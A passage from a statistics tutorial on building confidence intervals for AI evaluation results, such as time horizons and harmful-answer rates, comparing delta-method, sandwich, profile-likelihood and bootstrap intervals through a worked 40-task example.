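Suppose an AI passes 16 of 20 one-hour tasks and 11 of 20 four-hour tasks. Let *x* be the base-2 logarithm of the task length in hours, so that one hour is *x* = 0, four hours is *x* = 2, and each doubling adds one. The evaluator assumes that the chance of success follows a logistic curve, which falls smoothly from 1 to 0 as tasks get longer:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*a* − *bx*)), or equivalently ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *a* − *bx*

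Here *a* sets the success rate on one-hour tasks and *b* is the steepness. With two parameters and two task lengths, the best curve passes through both observed rates, so no computer search is needed. At one hour, *a* = ln(0.80/0.20) = 1.386. At four hours, *a* − 2*b* = ln(0.55/0.45) = 0.201, which gives *b* = 0.593. The curve crosses 50% where *a* − *bx* = 0, at *x* = *a*/*b* = 2.34. The 50% time horizon is 2^2.34, or about 5.1 hours.

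For a logistic curve, each group of *n* tasks adds *np*(1 − *p*) to the information about the curve's height at that length. The one-hour tasks add 20 × 0.80 × 0.20 = 3.2 and the four-hour tasks add 20 × 0.55 × 0.45 = 4.95. In terms of *a* and *b*, the two matrices are:

| | *a*, *a* | *a*, *b* | *b*, *b* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information matrix | 8.15 | −9.90 | 19.80 |
| Covariance matrix (its inverse) | 0.313 | 0.156 | 0.129 |

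The standard errors, which are the square roots of the variances, are 0.56 for *a* and 0.36 for *b*. Using the reciprocal of 19.80 alone as the variance of *b* would give a standard error of 0.22, which would be right only if the evaluator already knew *a*. Inverting the whole matrix accounts for the uncertainty in *a*.

### The delta method

The evaluator wants an interval for the horizon, which is a function of *a* and *b*. The delta method replaces the function by a straight-line approximation at the estimate. If *g* is the function, its variance is approximately

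Var(*g*) ≈ *g*ₐ² Var(*a*) + *g*_b² Var(*b*) + 2 *g*ₐ *g*_b Cov(*a*, *b*)

where *g*ₐ and *g*_b are the slopes of *g* with respect to each parameter. For *g* = *a*/*b*, the slopes are 1/*b* = 1.69 and −*a*/*b*² = −3.94. The three terms are 0.89, 2.00 and −2.08, which add up to 0.81. The standard error of the log2 horizon is the square root, 0.90, and the 95% interval runs from 0.57 to 4.10. In hours, that is about 1.5 to 17.

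Without the covariance term, the standard error here would be 1.70, nearly twice as large. Readers therefore can't work out an interval for the horizon from a paper that reports standard errors for the position and steepness of its curve but not their covariance.

The delta method requires the same conditions as the local interval, and also requires *g* to be nearly linear across the plausible range of the parameters. The second requirement is doubtful in this example because the local interval for the steepness *b*, −0.11 to 1.30, includes zero, and *a*/*b* grows without limit as *b* approaches zero.

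### The interval depends on the scale

The evaluator could have applied the delta method to the horizon in hours, 2^(*a*/*b*), instead of its logarithm. At 5.1 hours, the horizon changes at a rate of 5.06 × ln 2 = 3.51 hours per unit of log2 length, so the standard error is 3.51 × 0.90 = 3.2 hours. The 95% interval is then −1.1 to 11.2 hours. The data, curve and estimate are unchanged, but the lower end is now an impossible negative time and the upper end has dropped from 17 hours to 11.

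The two intervals differ because a local interval is symmetric on whichever scale the evaluator uses to compute it. An interval that extends equally far up and down in doublings extends much further up than down in hours. The choice of scale also matters for incident rates. For two harmful answers in 50, a local interval computed on the scale of log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), runs from 1.0% to 14.6% after conversion back to percentages. This is close to the Wilson interval and, unlike the textbook interval, includes no negative values.

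Fitting software often makes this choice without notifying the user. Programs commonly search over transformed "working" parameters, such as the logarithm of a quantity that must be positive, and then convert the results. *A gentle tutorial on accelerated parameter and confidence interval estimation* (2022), a guide to fitting models of hidden states, computes the Hessian on the working scale, uses the delta method to get standard errors for the natural parameters, and builds its intervals on the natural scale. For the horizon, this procedure would produce the interval with the negative lower end. Building the interval on the working scale and then converting its endpoints avoids this.

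A logarithmic scale is usually better for task lengths and other positive quantities. It keeps the interval above zero, but that doesn't guarantee good coverage. The best scale is the one on which the log-likelihood is closest to a parabola. If a developer had promised extra safeguards for any AI whose horizon might exceed 16 hours, the choice between the two scales would determine whether the promise applied. The evaluator should therefore choose the scale before seeing the result.

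The choice of scale matters less with more data. With ten times as many tasks and the same pass rates, the interval is 3.4 to 7.4 hours when computed on the log scale and 3.1 to 7.0 hours when computed in hours. The difference shrinks because more data shortens the interval, and any smooth change of scale is nearly linear over a short enough range.

### The sandwich covariance

The inverse information matrix is the right covariance only if the model describes how the data vary. Geyer's notes give an example with 30 numbers simulated from a heavy-tailed distribution with a spread of about 2.7. Geyer estimated the centre while assuming a spread of 1, and got a local interval of 2.08 to 3.16, with a standard error of 0.27. Two other interval methods based on the same likelihood gave almost the same range, but their agreement did not reveal that the spread was wrong, because all three methods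 assumed it. When Geyer fitted the spread as well, the standard error rose to 0.48.

The sandwich covariance estimates the variation from the data instead. It needs two matrices. *A* is the Hessian. To get *B*, the software takes the slopes of the log-likelihood for each observation separately, multiplies them together in pairs, and adds up the results over all observations. The covariance is

*A*⁻¹ *B* *A*⁻¹

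*B* measures how much the slope of the whole log-likelihood would vary from sample to sample, and the two copies of *A*⁻¹ convert that into variation in the estimate. If the model is right, *B* and −*A* are approximately equal in large samples, and the formula reduces to the inverse information matrix. *Get me out of this hole* (Hess, Bunch and Daly, 2025), a paper on models of how people choose between options, notes that some software offers the inverse of *B* alone as a third version. This is easy to compute but, like the inverse information matrix, depends on the model being right.

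Suppose the evaluator runs each of the 40 tasks twice and both attempts at a task always have the same outcome. The counts become 32 of 40 and 22 of 40. The Hessian doubles, so the standard error of the log2 horizon falls from 0.90 to 0.64, even though the second attempts added no information. A clustered sandwich adds up the slopes within each task before multiplying them. This makes *B* four times as large while *A* only doubles, so the standard error returns to 0.90. Miller's clustered formula for an average score uses the same principle. *RankJudge* (2026), a benchmark for AI judges, uses a sandwich clustered by pair for its ratings.

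Weighted likelihoods need the sandwich for a similar reason. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes how a public leaderboard turns votes into ratings. Users vote for the better of two anonymous chatbots' answers, and a logistic model estimates each chatbot's strength from the votes. The site shows some pairs more often than others, so the fit weights each vote by one over the probability of showing that pair. Using the Hessian alone would count a vote with a weight of ten as ten separate votes. Chiang and colleagues compared sandwich intervals with bootstrap intervals in simulations and chose the sandwich because its intervals were smaller in large samples.

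The live leaderboard nevertheless used the bootstrap for some time. LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records a later switch to a closed-form interval based on large-sample theory, after a comparison showed that the two methods agreed closely. LMArena reports that the switch and other code improvements together made the ranking software more than 30 times faster. A leaderboard with hundreds of thousands of votes is close to ideal for a large-sample formula, so the agreement there is not evidence that the methods would agree on 40 tasks.

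The sandwich method still assumes many independent observations or clusters. Certara's *Standard Errors*, a software manual page, points out that it can be less efficient than the plain Hessian method when the model is right. It also can't correct for a wrong curve. If success doesn't follow a logistic curve, the estimate approaches the horizon of the best-fitting logistic curve as data accumulate. The sandwich interval describes the uncertainty about that horizon, which may differ from the length at which the AI actually succeeds half the time.

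### When a local interval is trustworthy

Local intervals work well when there is a lot of data, the log-likelihood is nearly parabolic across the whole interval, and the estimate is well away from any boundary. These conditions mostly held in *Efficient Maximum-Likelihood Inference For The Isolation-With-Initial-Migration Model With Potentially Asymmetric Gene Flow* (2016), a population-genetics paper, where the local intervals were very similar to the more accurate profile-likelihood intervals for all but one parameter.

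Boundaries cause problems even in simple fits. If the AI in the example had passed all 20 one-hour tasks, a steeper curve would always fit better, and the estimate of *b* would grow without limit. Software stops at some finite value and reports a standard error that depends on where it stopped. The standard error of *b* is 3.5 if the software stops when the fitted chance of success at one hour is 99.9%, and 11.2 if it stops at 99.99%.

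McCullough and Vinod proposed a series of checks in 2003, which Hess and colleagues restate for users of fitting software:

- The gradient, meaning the set of slopes with respect to all the parameters, should be close to zero at the estimate. Otherwise the search stopped before reaching a peak.
- The last steps of the search should shrink at the rate expected of the search method.
- The Hessian should have only negative eigenvalues, which means that the log-likelihood bends downwards in every direction. Most software minimises the negative log-likelihood, in which case they should all be positive. The Hessian should also be well conditioned, meaning that its largest and smallest eigenvalues do not differ enormously in size.
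- The log-likelihood should actually be close to a parabola. Checking this requires refitting the model at other parameter values, as a profile likelihood does.

A badly conditioned Hessian usually means the data can't separate two parameters. If all 40 tasks had taken four hours, many combinations of *a* and *b* would fit equally well, one eigenvalue would be zero, and the matrix would have no inverse. This is normal in neural networks. The ratio between eigenvalues also depends on the parameters' units, so the evaluator should put the parameters on comparable scales before interpreting it.

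The worked example passes the first and third checks. The gradient is zero because the curve fits both rates exactly, and the information matrix has eigenvalues of 25.5 and 2.5. The likelihood for a logistic curve of this kind also has only one peak, so there is no better optimum elsewhere. The interval of 1.5 to 17 hours is still questionable, because the interval for the steepness includes zero. A flat curve at the AI's overall pass rate of 67.5% would never fall to 50%, so the horizon would have no upper limit. The profile interval for the same 40 tasks can show this possibility, but the local interval can't. *Estimating uncertainty of model parameters obtained using numerical optimisation* (Brastein, Lie and colleagues, 2019) explains that intervals based on curvature are always symmetric and, as long as the estimated variance is positive, finite, even when the data leave a parameter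 unbounded.

### The optimiser's own matrix

Some standard errors come from a rough approximation of the inverse Hessian rather than from the Hessian itself. Many programs search for the peak with an algorithm called BFGS, which saves time by building up this approximation from the changes in gradient at each step. According to the documentation of SciPy's *minimize(method='BFGS')*, a widely used Python routine, the approximation starts by default as the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The search ends successfully once the gradient is small enough.

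An evaluator who restarts a finished fit from the fitted values to check convergence may therefore get the identity matrix back, because the search stops before taking a step. In the worked example, *a* and *b* would then each appear to have a standard error of 1, whatever the number of tasks, and the interval for the horizon would run from about one minute to 1,700 hours.

Breuer (2022), in *For a better usage of BFGS for MLE*, suggested that the statistics package statsmodels take its standard errors from this running matrix. Doing so would save computation and sometimes give a finite answer when the directly calculated Hessian has no inverse. A maintainer replied that a related algorithm's approximation is "pretty bad" if the search takes only a few steps or starts at the optimum. A Hessian that can't be inverted is also a warning about the fit, so getting a finite answer anyway isn't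 really an advantage. The code that Breuer quoted recalculates the Hessian at the estimate and checks its eigenvalues. If any is not positive, it issues a warning and gives no standard errors.

Even an exact Hessian gives wrong standard errors if it is the Hessian of the wrong function. Machine-learning code often minimises the average loss per observation instead of the total. For the 40 tasks, the Hessian of the average is 40 times too small, which inflates the standard error of the log2 horizon from 0.90 to 5.7. Adding a penalty for large parameter values also changes the Hessian. A reply in *Calculation of Hessian for Scipy minimization*, a mailing-list discussion, warns that the inverse Hessian isn't the covariance for arbitrary objective functions, and that those cases need a sandwich estimator.

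## Profile-likelihood intervals

The local interval for the 40 tasks ends at 17 hours because it treats the log-likelihood as a parabola. A profile-likelihood interval uses the actual log-likelihood instead. The evaluator fixes a candidate horizon, refits the model's other parameters, and records how much worse the fit is than the best overall. The interval includes every candidate that fits nearly as well as the estimate, however far from the estimate it is.

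### The cut-off of 1.92

A single rate is the simplest case because there are no other parameters to refit. For two harmful answers in 50, the log-likelihood peaks at −8.40 when *p* is 4%. It is 1.27 units lower at 10% and 3.20 units lower at 15%. The 95% interval contains the rates that fit nearly as well as the best one, meaning that their log-likelihood is within 1.92 units of the peak. It runs from about 0.7% to 11.8%, so it includes 10% but not 15%. Since e^−1.92 is about 0.15, every rate in the interval makes the observed answers at least 15% as probable as the best-fitting rate does.

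The number 1.92 comes from a theorem that S. S. Wilks published in 1938. Suppose we fit a model twice, once freely and once with one parameter held at its true value. The log-likelihood drops in the second fit, and over many large samples, twice this drop follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom, which is the distribution of the square of a standard normal variable. This is because the drop near the peak is roughly ½(*θ̂* − *θ*)²/SE², so twice the drop is the squared distance between the estimate and the true value, in standard errors. That distance is below 1.96 in 95% of samples, so its square is below 3.84 and the drop is below half that, 1.92. The interval of all values with a drop below 1.92 therefore contains the true value in 95% of samples.

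A 99% interval uses a cut-off of 3.32. A joint 95% region for two parameters uses 3.00, because twice the drop in log-likelihood then has two degrees of freedom. The cut-off doesn't depend on how many other parameters are refitted. *Likelihood and all that*, a textbook chapter on fitting ecological models, also mentions Edwards's suggestion to include all values whose log-likelihood is within 2 units of the peak, a factor of about 7.4 in likelihood, but states no coverage for the resulting interval.

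*Searching for new physics with profile likelihoods* (2019), written for particle physicists, lists the conditions that Wilks's theorem requires. There must be enough data, the parameters must be identifiable, and the true value must not lie at the edge of its allowed range. The restricted model must also be a special case of the full one, and one of the two must be correct. AI evaluations regularly violate some of these conditions.

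### Profiling the forty tasks

The AI in the example passed 16 of 20 one-hour tasks and 11 of 20 four-hour tasks. To profile the horizon, the evaluator first has to make it a parameter of the model. The curve crosses 50% at *h* = *a*/*b* on the log2 scale, so *a* can be replaced by *bh*:

ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *b*(*h* − *x*)

The steepness *b* is now a nuisance parameter, and the profile log-likelihood is

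ℓₚ(*h*) = the maximum of ℓ(*h*, *b*) over all *b* ≥ 0

The restriction on *b* allows only curves that fall or stay level as tasks get longer. The evaluator fixes *h*, finds the best *b*, records the log-likelihood and moves on to the next *h*:

| Horizon held at | Best steepness | Fitted pass rates at 1 and 4 hours | Drop in log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 0.51 | 62.5% and 37.5% | 2.69 |
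| 2.31 hours | 0.64 | 69% and 38% | 1.92 |
| 4 hours | 0.69 | 80% and 50% | 0.10 |
| 5.06 hours (the estimate) | 0.59 | 80% and 55% | 0 |
| 8 hours | 0.43 | 78% and 60% | 0.14 |
| 16 hours | 0.28 | 76% and 64% | 0.43 |
| 64 hours | 0.16 | 73% and 66% | 0.78 |
| 1,024 hours | 0.09 | 71% and 67% | 1.06 |
| No limit (flat curve) | 0 | 67.5% and 67.5% | 1.45 |

A horizon of two hours fits badly because the curve would have to be below 50% at four hours, where the AI passed 55% of the tasks. The drop in log-likelihood from its maximum shrinks to 1.92 at a horizon of about 2.3 hours, which is the lower end of the interval.

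The 95% interval for the horizon runs from 2.3 hours to infinity. Longer horizons need shallower curves, and as the curve flattens, the two fitted pass rates approach the overall rate of 67.5%. A completely flat curve, which has no finite horizon, has a log-likelihood only 1.45 below that of the best fit, which is within the 95% cutoff of 1.92. An AI that does equally well at both lengths could plausibly get 16 passes out of 20 at one length and 11 out of 20 at the other.

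Lowering the confidence level to 90% doesn't help much. The cut-off is then 1.35, so the interval does have an upper end, but it is roughly 20 million years.

An evaluator can report these results as "at least 2.3 hours". The results from the 40 tasks don't rule out a horizon above 16 hours, the level at which the developer in the earlier example promised extra safeguards. They are only about 1.5 times as probable under the best fit as under a horizon of 16 hours.

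The same flat curve affects the 80% horizon, the task length at which the AI succeeds four times in five. The estimate is exactly one hour, since the AI passed 80% of the one-hour tasks. But a flat curve at 67.5% doesn't reach 80% at any length, so this interval has no lower end above zero. Its upper end also happens to be about 2.3 hours.

### Why the local interval hid this

The local method measures the curvature at 5.06 hours and extends the resulting parabola in both directions. At 16 hours the parabola has dropped by 1.70 units but the profile by only 0.43, and at 64 hours the parabola has dropped by 8.3 and the profile by 0.78. The parabola must eventually reach the cut-off, but the profile levels off. At shorter horizons the parabola drops too slowly. At 2.31 hours it has dropped by 0.79 and the profile by 1.92, so the local lower end of 1.5 hours is too low. The local interval of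 1.5 to 17 hours therefore includes short horizons that fit badly and excludes long ones that fit well.

Another shortcut, called a slice, is to vary the horizon while keeping the steepness at its best-fit value of 0.59. In the example, the slice stays within 1.92 units of the peak from 2.3 to 11.7 hours. The upper end is an artefact of fixing the steepness, because a long horizon fits well only if the curve can become shallower. *Likelihood and all that* calls slicing "simple, but usually wrong" and notes that slices are steeper than profiles. A slice is still useful for a quick look at the log-likelihood, since it requires no refitting.

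### Changing the scale

A profile interval doesn't depend on the scale used for the parameter. A horizon of 16 hours and a log2 horizon of 4 describe the same curve, with the same best steepness and the same drop of 0.43, so the interval includes both or neither. The local method gave 1.5 to 17 hours on the log scale and −1.1 to 11.2 hours on the linear scale, while the profile gives 2.3 hours to infinity on both. For two harmful answers in 50, the profile interval is 0.7% to 11.8% whether the evaluator works with percentages or log-odds, and neither end can be negative.

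*Profile-Wise Analysis*, a guide to likelihood methods for mechanistic models, points out that the evaluator can also profile any quantity that depends on the parameters. Doing so requires neither the delta method nor a covariance matrix.

### Structural and practical non-identifiability

More data would give the horizon in the example an upper limit. With ten times as many tasks and the same pass rates, every drop in the table is ten times as large. The flat curve is then 14.5 units below the best fit, and the profile-likelihood interval is 3.7 to 8.9 hours. The local interval for the same data is fairly close, at 3.4 to 7.4 hours.

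In other cases, more data of the same kind doesn't help. Suppose all 40 tasks took four hours and the AI passed 55% of them. Every horizon longer than four hours then fits equally well, given the right steepness. Four thousand more four-hour tasks would still leave the interval without an upper limit, so the evaluator needs tasks of a different length.

*Structural and practical identifiability analysis of partially observed dynamical models* (Raue, Kreutz and colleagues, 2009) distinguishes these cases by the shape of the profile. If the profile is perfectly flat, the parameter is structurally non-identifiable because the model contains a redundancy that lets different parameter values predict the same observations. If the profile has a single best value but stays within the cut-off on one or both sides, the parameter is practically non-identifiable, meaning that the model could determine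 it but the available data are insufficient. If the profile passes the cut-off on both sides, the parameter is identifiable and the crossing points are the ends of the interval. The 40-task example is practically non-identifiable on its upper side.

Raue and colleagues applied this method to a seven-parameter model of a cell signalling pathway. Four parameters had flat profiles because the experiment had measured concentrations only in arbitrary units. The local method still gave these four finite intervals, but they spanned more than 60 powers of ten. The local interval was more misleading for a fifth parameter, the rate at which a protein enters the cell nucleus. It covered a little over one power of ten and looked unremarkable, but the parameter's profile-likelihood interval had no upper limit. When the researchers added two simulated measurements, including one absolute concentration,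 six of the seven parameters were identifiable.

Sometimes the better remedy is to report only the combinations of parameters that the data determine. Murphy, Maclaren and Simpson (2023), in *Implementing measurement error models in a likelihood-based framework*, give the example of a population that spreads at speed 2√(*λD*), where *λ* is its growth rate and *D* its diffusivity. Measuring the speed determines the product *λD* but not *λ* or *D* separately. Simpson and Baker (2024), in *Parameter identifiability, parameter estimation and model prediction for differential equation models*, rewrite a model with this kind of redundancy in terms of the combinations that the data determine.

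Several researchers have used the shape of time-horizon curves to argue that an AI's hazard, meaning its risk of failing in the next minute of a task, declines as the task goes on. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that the curve can't support this conclusion. If tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, the AI fails the hard ones early and the tasks still running are mostly easy, so the average hazard falls even if the hazard within each task is constant. In Zhao's model, the hazard within a task falls if a parameter *k* is below 1, stays constant if *k* is 1, and rises if *k* is above 1. The values *k* = 0.8, *k* = 1 and *k* = 2 fit one of the paper's horizon curves exactly equally well, so the profile likelihood for *k* stays flat over that range however many tasks the evaluator adds.

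Running the same tasks twice supplies the missing information. If *S*(*t*) is the chance of one success on a task of length *t*, the chance that two runs both succeed is *S*(2^(1/*k*) *t*). Two successes are therefore as likely as one success on a task twice as long if *k* = 1, or 1.4 times as long if *k* = 2. This works only if the runs are independent once we know the task, and if difficulty varies in the same way at every length. Correlated runs generally push the estimate towards a rising hazard. Zhao applied the method to public data. The results for five leading models pointed to *k* above 1 in an older release, but in a newer release they depended on how the human completion times had been obtained.

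### Finding the end points

A grid of 30 horizons takes 30 one-parameter fits, which require almost no computation. Larger models require more, since profiling one of *n* parameters means refitting the other *n* − 1 at every grid point, and a two-dimensional profile on a 50 × 50 grid needs 2,500 refits. Profiling is still practical for larger models when only a few parameters matter, although *Likelihood and all that* considers it impractical beyond two or three parameters. Raue and colleagues needed about 54 seconds per parameter on a 1 GHz processor for their seven-parameter model, and different parameters can be profiled in parallel.

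Starting each refit from the solution at the previous grid point saves time. A refit that stops short of the best fit makes the drop in likelihood look too large, which can wrongly exclude a value and narrow the interval. If a refit has a higher likelihood than the supposed overall best, the original search missed the peak. *Optimal experiment design for practical parameter identifiability and model discrimination* (2025) notes that a profile with several peaks may give an interval in separate pieces. A program that searches outwards from the estimate and stops where the profile first crosses the threshold will miss the other pieces.

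Faster algorithms don't use a grid. Some search for the point where the profile crosses the cut-off, refitting the nuisance parameters at each step. Others treat the upper end as a constrained optimisation problem, adjusting all the parameters at once to make the parameter of interest as large as possible while keeping the log-likelihood within 1.92 of its maximum. Venzon and Moolgavkar's 1988 method is of this second kind. It repeatedly approximates the log-likelihood by a quadratic surface and moves to where that surface meets the cut-off. The method is fast if the approximation is good, but may go badly wrong if it isn't.

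*A robust and efficient algorithm to find profile likelihood confidence intervals* introduces RVM, a more robust version of the Venzon–Moolgavkar method. RVM accepts a jump only if the quadratic approximation matches the actual log-likelihood at the landing point, and otherwise tries a shorter one. To detect when an interval has no upper limit, it takes a very large step (ten billion units by default) and checks whether the log-likelihood is still above the cut-off. The paper compared RVM with six other methods on simulated logistic regressions with 3 or 11 parameters, using 200 data sets per setting. An algorithm succeeded if it reported convergence and landed within either 5% or 0.001 of the correct end point. RVM's success rate never fell below 90%. The next most reliable method, a binary search, fell to 52% in its worst setting, and the original Venzon–Moolgavkar method fell to about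 10%. Local intervals matched the profile end points at most 17% of the time in the models with curved effects.

These rates measure how often an algorithm finds the end point of the profile interval. They don't measure coverage, so an algorithm with a 90% success rate can produce intervals that contain the true value more or less than 90% of the time. RVM needs the matrix of second derivatives, which becomes a burden with more than about 1,000 parameters, and it can still converge to the wrong end point if the problem has several local solutions.

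An evaluator can check whether the 95% interval for a time horizon has an upper limit without computing the profile. They fit a flat curve, which requires only the overall pass rate, and compare its log-likelihood with the maximum. If the overall pass rate is above 50% and the difference is less than 1.92, the interval has no upper limit.

### When 1.92 is the wrong cut-off

With little data, the doubled drop may not follow the chi-squared distribution closely. If a chatbot's true rate of harmful answers is 4% and evaluators each send it 50 requests, the likelihood interval contains the true rate only 86% of the time, slightly less often than the textbook interval. Most of the misses come from tests with no harmful answers, where the interval ends at 3.8%. If the true rate were 3.7%, the intervals from those tests would contain it, and coverage would be 96%. For a plain rate, there is little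 reason to prefer the likelihood interval to the Wilson interval, which has 95% coverage at the 4% rate and requires no search.

A test with no harmful answers is also a boundary case, because the estimated rate of zero is the lowest possible. For 100 answers, the log-likelihood is 100 ln(1 − *p*), which falls 1.92 below its maximum at *p* = 1.9%. The exact Clopper–Pearson limit is 3.6%. A chatbot with a true rate of 2% gives 100 harmless answers in a row 13% of the time, so an upper limit below 2% is far too low. The rule of three corresponds to a drop of 3.00, the natural logarithm of 20, and the Clopper–Pearson limit corresponds to a drop of 3.69. Changing the scale doesn't fix this, since the profile interval is the same on every scale.

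Boundaries can also make the interval too cautious. *Cover Your Bases* (2022) describes a physics model in which an effect cannot be negative, although random error can make its measurement negative. If the true effect is zero, half of all measurements are negative and the fit returns exactly zero, so there is no drop. The 1.92 cut-off then gives 97.5% coverage instead of the intended 95%. In either situation, the evaluator can simulate many data sets from the fitted model and choose a better cut-off from the distribution of drops.

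Dependent outcomes are a more common problem in AI evaluations. If the evaluator runs each of the 40 tasks twice and both runs always have the same outcome, as in the sandwich example, every drop in the log-likelihood doubles. The flat curve is then 2.90 units below the best fit, so the interval now has an upper limit and runs from about 2.8 to 260 hours.

Real runs are strongly but not perfectly correlated. METR, the research non-profit that introduced the time horizon, usually has each AI attempt each task about eight times. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, say the assumption that all these outcomes are independent given the task lengths is "certainly wrong". According to Zhao, they found that 83% of the sets of repeated runs had the same outcome every time, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent. One of their models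 gives every task its own difficulty, lets tasks in the same family share part of it, and allows repeated runs to be correlated. Profiling the likelihood of such a model would at least count the evidence correctly, if the model is right.

A wrong model can also invalidate the interval even when all outcomes are independent, as the wrong spread did in Geyer's example. Murphy and colleagues warn that assuming the usual bell-shaped measurement error without justification can produce poor estimates and impossible predictions, such as negative concentrations. For a time horizon, the profile includes every logistic curve that falls or stays level, but no other curves. The interval's lower end of 2.3 hours depends on that restriction because the AI in the example attempted no tasks between one and four hours.

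The 1.92 cut-off doesn't apply if the function being maximised isn't a log-likelihood. In a March 2026 post on its modelling choices, METR describes a fit that weights each task by one over the square root of the size of its task family, so that large families don't dominate. Nguyen and Fithian point out that only the unweighted version is a maximum-likelihood fit. If every task in the worked example belonged to a family of four, each would have a weight of ½. The estimate would still be 5.1 hours, but every drop would be half as large, and the 1.92 rule would put the lower end at 1.4 hours instead of 2.3. Rescaling the weights to average one would bring back 2.3 hours. The data and the fitted curve are the same in both cases, so Wilks's theorem doesn't justify 95% coverage for either number.

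Penalties cause a similar problem. Until March 2026, METR's fit subtracted the square of the steepness from the weighted log-likelihood, which made all the curves slightly too shallow. METR called the penalty a mistake, and removing it lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. In a penalised profile, part of the drop between two horizons comes from the penalty, so the size of the drop no longer measures the evidence from the outcomes.

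Some researchers pick a cut-off by hand for such functions. *Threshold Geometry, Bifurcation, and Data-Driven Analysis of a Vaccination-Treatment Model* (2026), a study of hepatitis B, accepts every parameter value whose fitting error is at most ten times the minimum. This can show which parameters the data constrain only weakly, but the ranges have no known coverage. METR obtains its confidence intervals by resampling task families, then tasks, then attempts, and repeating the weighted fit each time. This method requires no cut-off on the log-likelihood.

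## Bootstrap and Bayesian intervals

A bootstrap interval comes from repeated fits to resampled data and needs no curvature or cut-off. For the 40 tasks, its upper limit depends on how the evaluator handles resamples that have no horizon. A Bayesian interval requires a prior, and its upper limit for these tasks depends on that prior.

### The percentile bootstrap

The basic version takes four steps:

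1. Draw 20 tasks with replacement from the one-hour tasks and 20 from the four-hour tasks. Some tasks will appear several times and others not at all.
2. Fit the curve to this new data set and record the horizon.
3. Repeat steps 1 and 2 many times. Bowyer and colleagues use 10,000 resamples.
4. Sort the recorded horizons. The 95% interval runs from the 2.5th percentile to the 97.5th.

The procedure works for any metric that software can compute, including weighted fits like METR's. It gives the same interval in hours as in log2 hours, because both scales put the horizons in the same order.

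The bootstrap's weakness is that it treats the observed data as the whole population. If a chatbot gave no harmful answers in 50, no resample contains one, and the bootstrap interval is 0% to 0%. For two harmful answers in 50, the interval is 0% to 10%, while the Wilson interval extends to 13.5%. Bowyer and colleagues found that bootstrap intervals fell short of their stated coverage on small samples. Arawjo found the same for nearly every bootstrap variant, and on paired pass/fail data none reached 95% coverage even with 100 items. Arawjo advises against bootstrap intervals for fewer than 100 items.

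*Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (Anglin, 2026) proposes adding one artificial success and one artificial failure to the data before resampling. For two harmful answers in 50, this correction raises the upper end of the interval to 13.5%. In the paper's simulations with 10 to 250 independent items, the corrected intervals consistently reached 95% coverage.

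### Resamples without a horizon

In about 6% of resamples of the 40 tasks, the AI does at least as well on four-hour tasks as on one-hour tasks. In half of these, the two pass rates are equal, so the curve is flat and has no 50% point. In the other half, the curve rises with task length. The formula *a*/*b* still gives a number, but it is the length above which the AI succeeds more than half the time, and it is usually less than an hour.

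The evaluator has to decide what to do with these resamples:

| Treatment of the 6% | 95% interval for the horizon |
|---|---|
| Count them as horizons without limit | 2.3 hours to infinity |
| Drop them | 2.3 to about 430 hours |
| Drop flat curves and use *a*/*b* for rising ones | 0.5 to about 430 hours |

A 95% interval leaves 2.5% of the resamples above its upper end. Since 6% of the resamples have no finite horizon, the interval has no upper limit, and neither does the profile interval.

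Dropping the 6% hides this, because it removes the resamples that point most strongly to a long horizon and gives readers an upper limit that the data don't support. This can happen by accident, since some software skips missing values when it computes percentiles. The figure of 430 hours is also unstable, and another run of 10,000 resamples could easily give 170.

Evaluators sometimes have to exclude resamples, and they should report how many they excluded and why. Anglin leaves out resamples with no positive cases, because some metrics can't be calculated for them, and says so. Refits that fail because the search stopped early need a different remedy. More tasks would also help here, since with ten times as many and the same pass rates, almost every resample would have a horizon.

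### Choosing what to resample

In the earlier case, the evaluator runs each of the 40 tasks twice and gets the same outcome both times. Resampling the 80 runs separately cuts the share of resamples without a horizon from 6% to about 1%, which gives the interval a spurious upper limit. Resampling tasks, and keeping both runs of each task together, leaves the share at 6%.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), a safety study of language models, therefore resamples clusters, never single rows. For some results, its researchers had kept only the overall rate across 670 responses to 52 prompts. They could not run a cluster bootstrap on these, so they calculated a Wilson interval using a sample size of 52 instead of 670. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) also resamples whole test items, because all the verdicts on one item concern the same record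 of an AI's actions.

The resampling should imitate how the data were sampled. In an example from *Bootstrapping Clustered Data in R using lmeresampler* (2021), researchers who chose schools at random and observed every student should resample only the schools, while those who also sampled students should resample both. *The wild bootstrap for multilevel models* (2015) adds a case in which the groups are fixed, such as a given set of countries, and only the people within them should vary. A developer's list of requests that it has promised to block is fixed in the same way. Resampling only the attempts at each request gives an interval for that list, and resampling the requests as well gives one for similar requests.

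Time-horizon tasks have three levels. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, group similar tasks into families, such as one that asks for crossword puzzles of different sizes. A hierarchical bootstrap, which they use for their intervals, goes through the levels in order:

1. Draw as many families as the data contain, with replacement.
2. Within each drawn family, draw tasks with replacement.
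3. Within each drawn task, draw attempts with replacement.
4. Fit the curve, record the horizon and start again.

The interval then covers variation in all three, so it applies to the horizon on new tasks from new families of the same kind. Without the first step, it would apply only to the existing families.

Statisticians disagree about whether to also resample at lower levels, such as attempts within each task. *Regression Analysis of Proportion Outcomes with Random Effects* (2018) cites a result by McCullagh that resampling again within clusters is conservative and unnecessary. Each task's average already includes random variation from its attempts, so resampling both tasks and attempts counts that variation twice.

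Anglin simulated texts by different people, with a classifier that was right about 90% of the time but did better on some people's texts than on others'. With three texts per person, resampling texts within each person as well as resampling people adds nearly 50% to the variance, and the hierarchical intervals were too wide. With 30 texts per person it adds only about 20%, which helped offset the bootstrap's tendency to give overly narrow intervals when there are few clusters. For 20 people with about 30 texts each, coverage was 94.7% with hierarchical resampling and 91.7% when only people were resampled, both with artificial observations added. An evaluator with few families and many attempts per task therefore has some reason to resample at every level.

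### Bayesian intervals for a fitted metric

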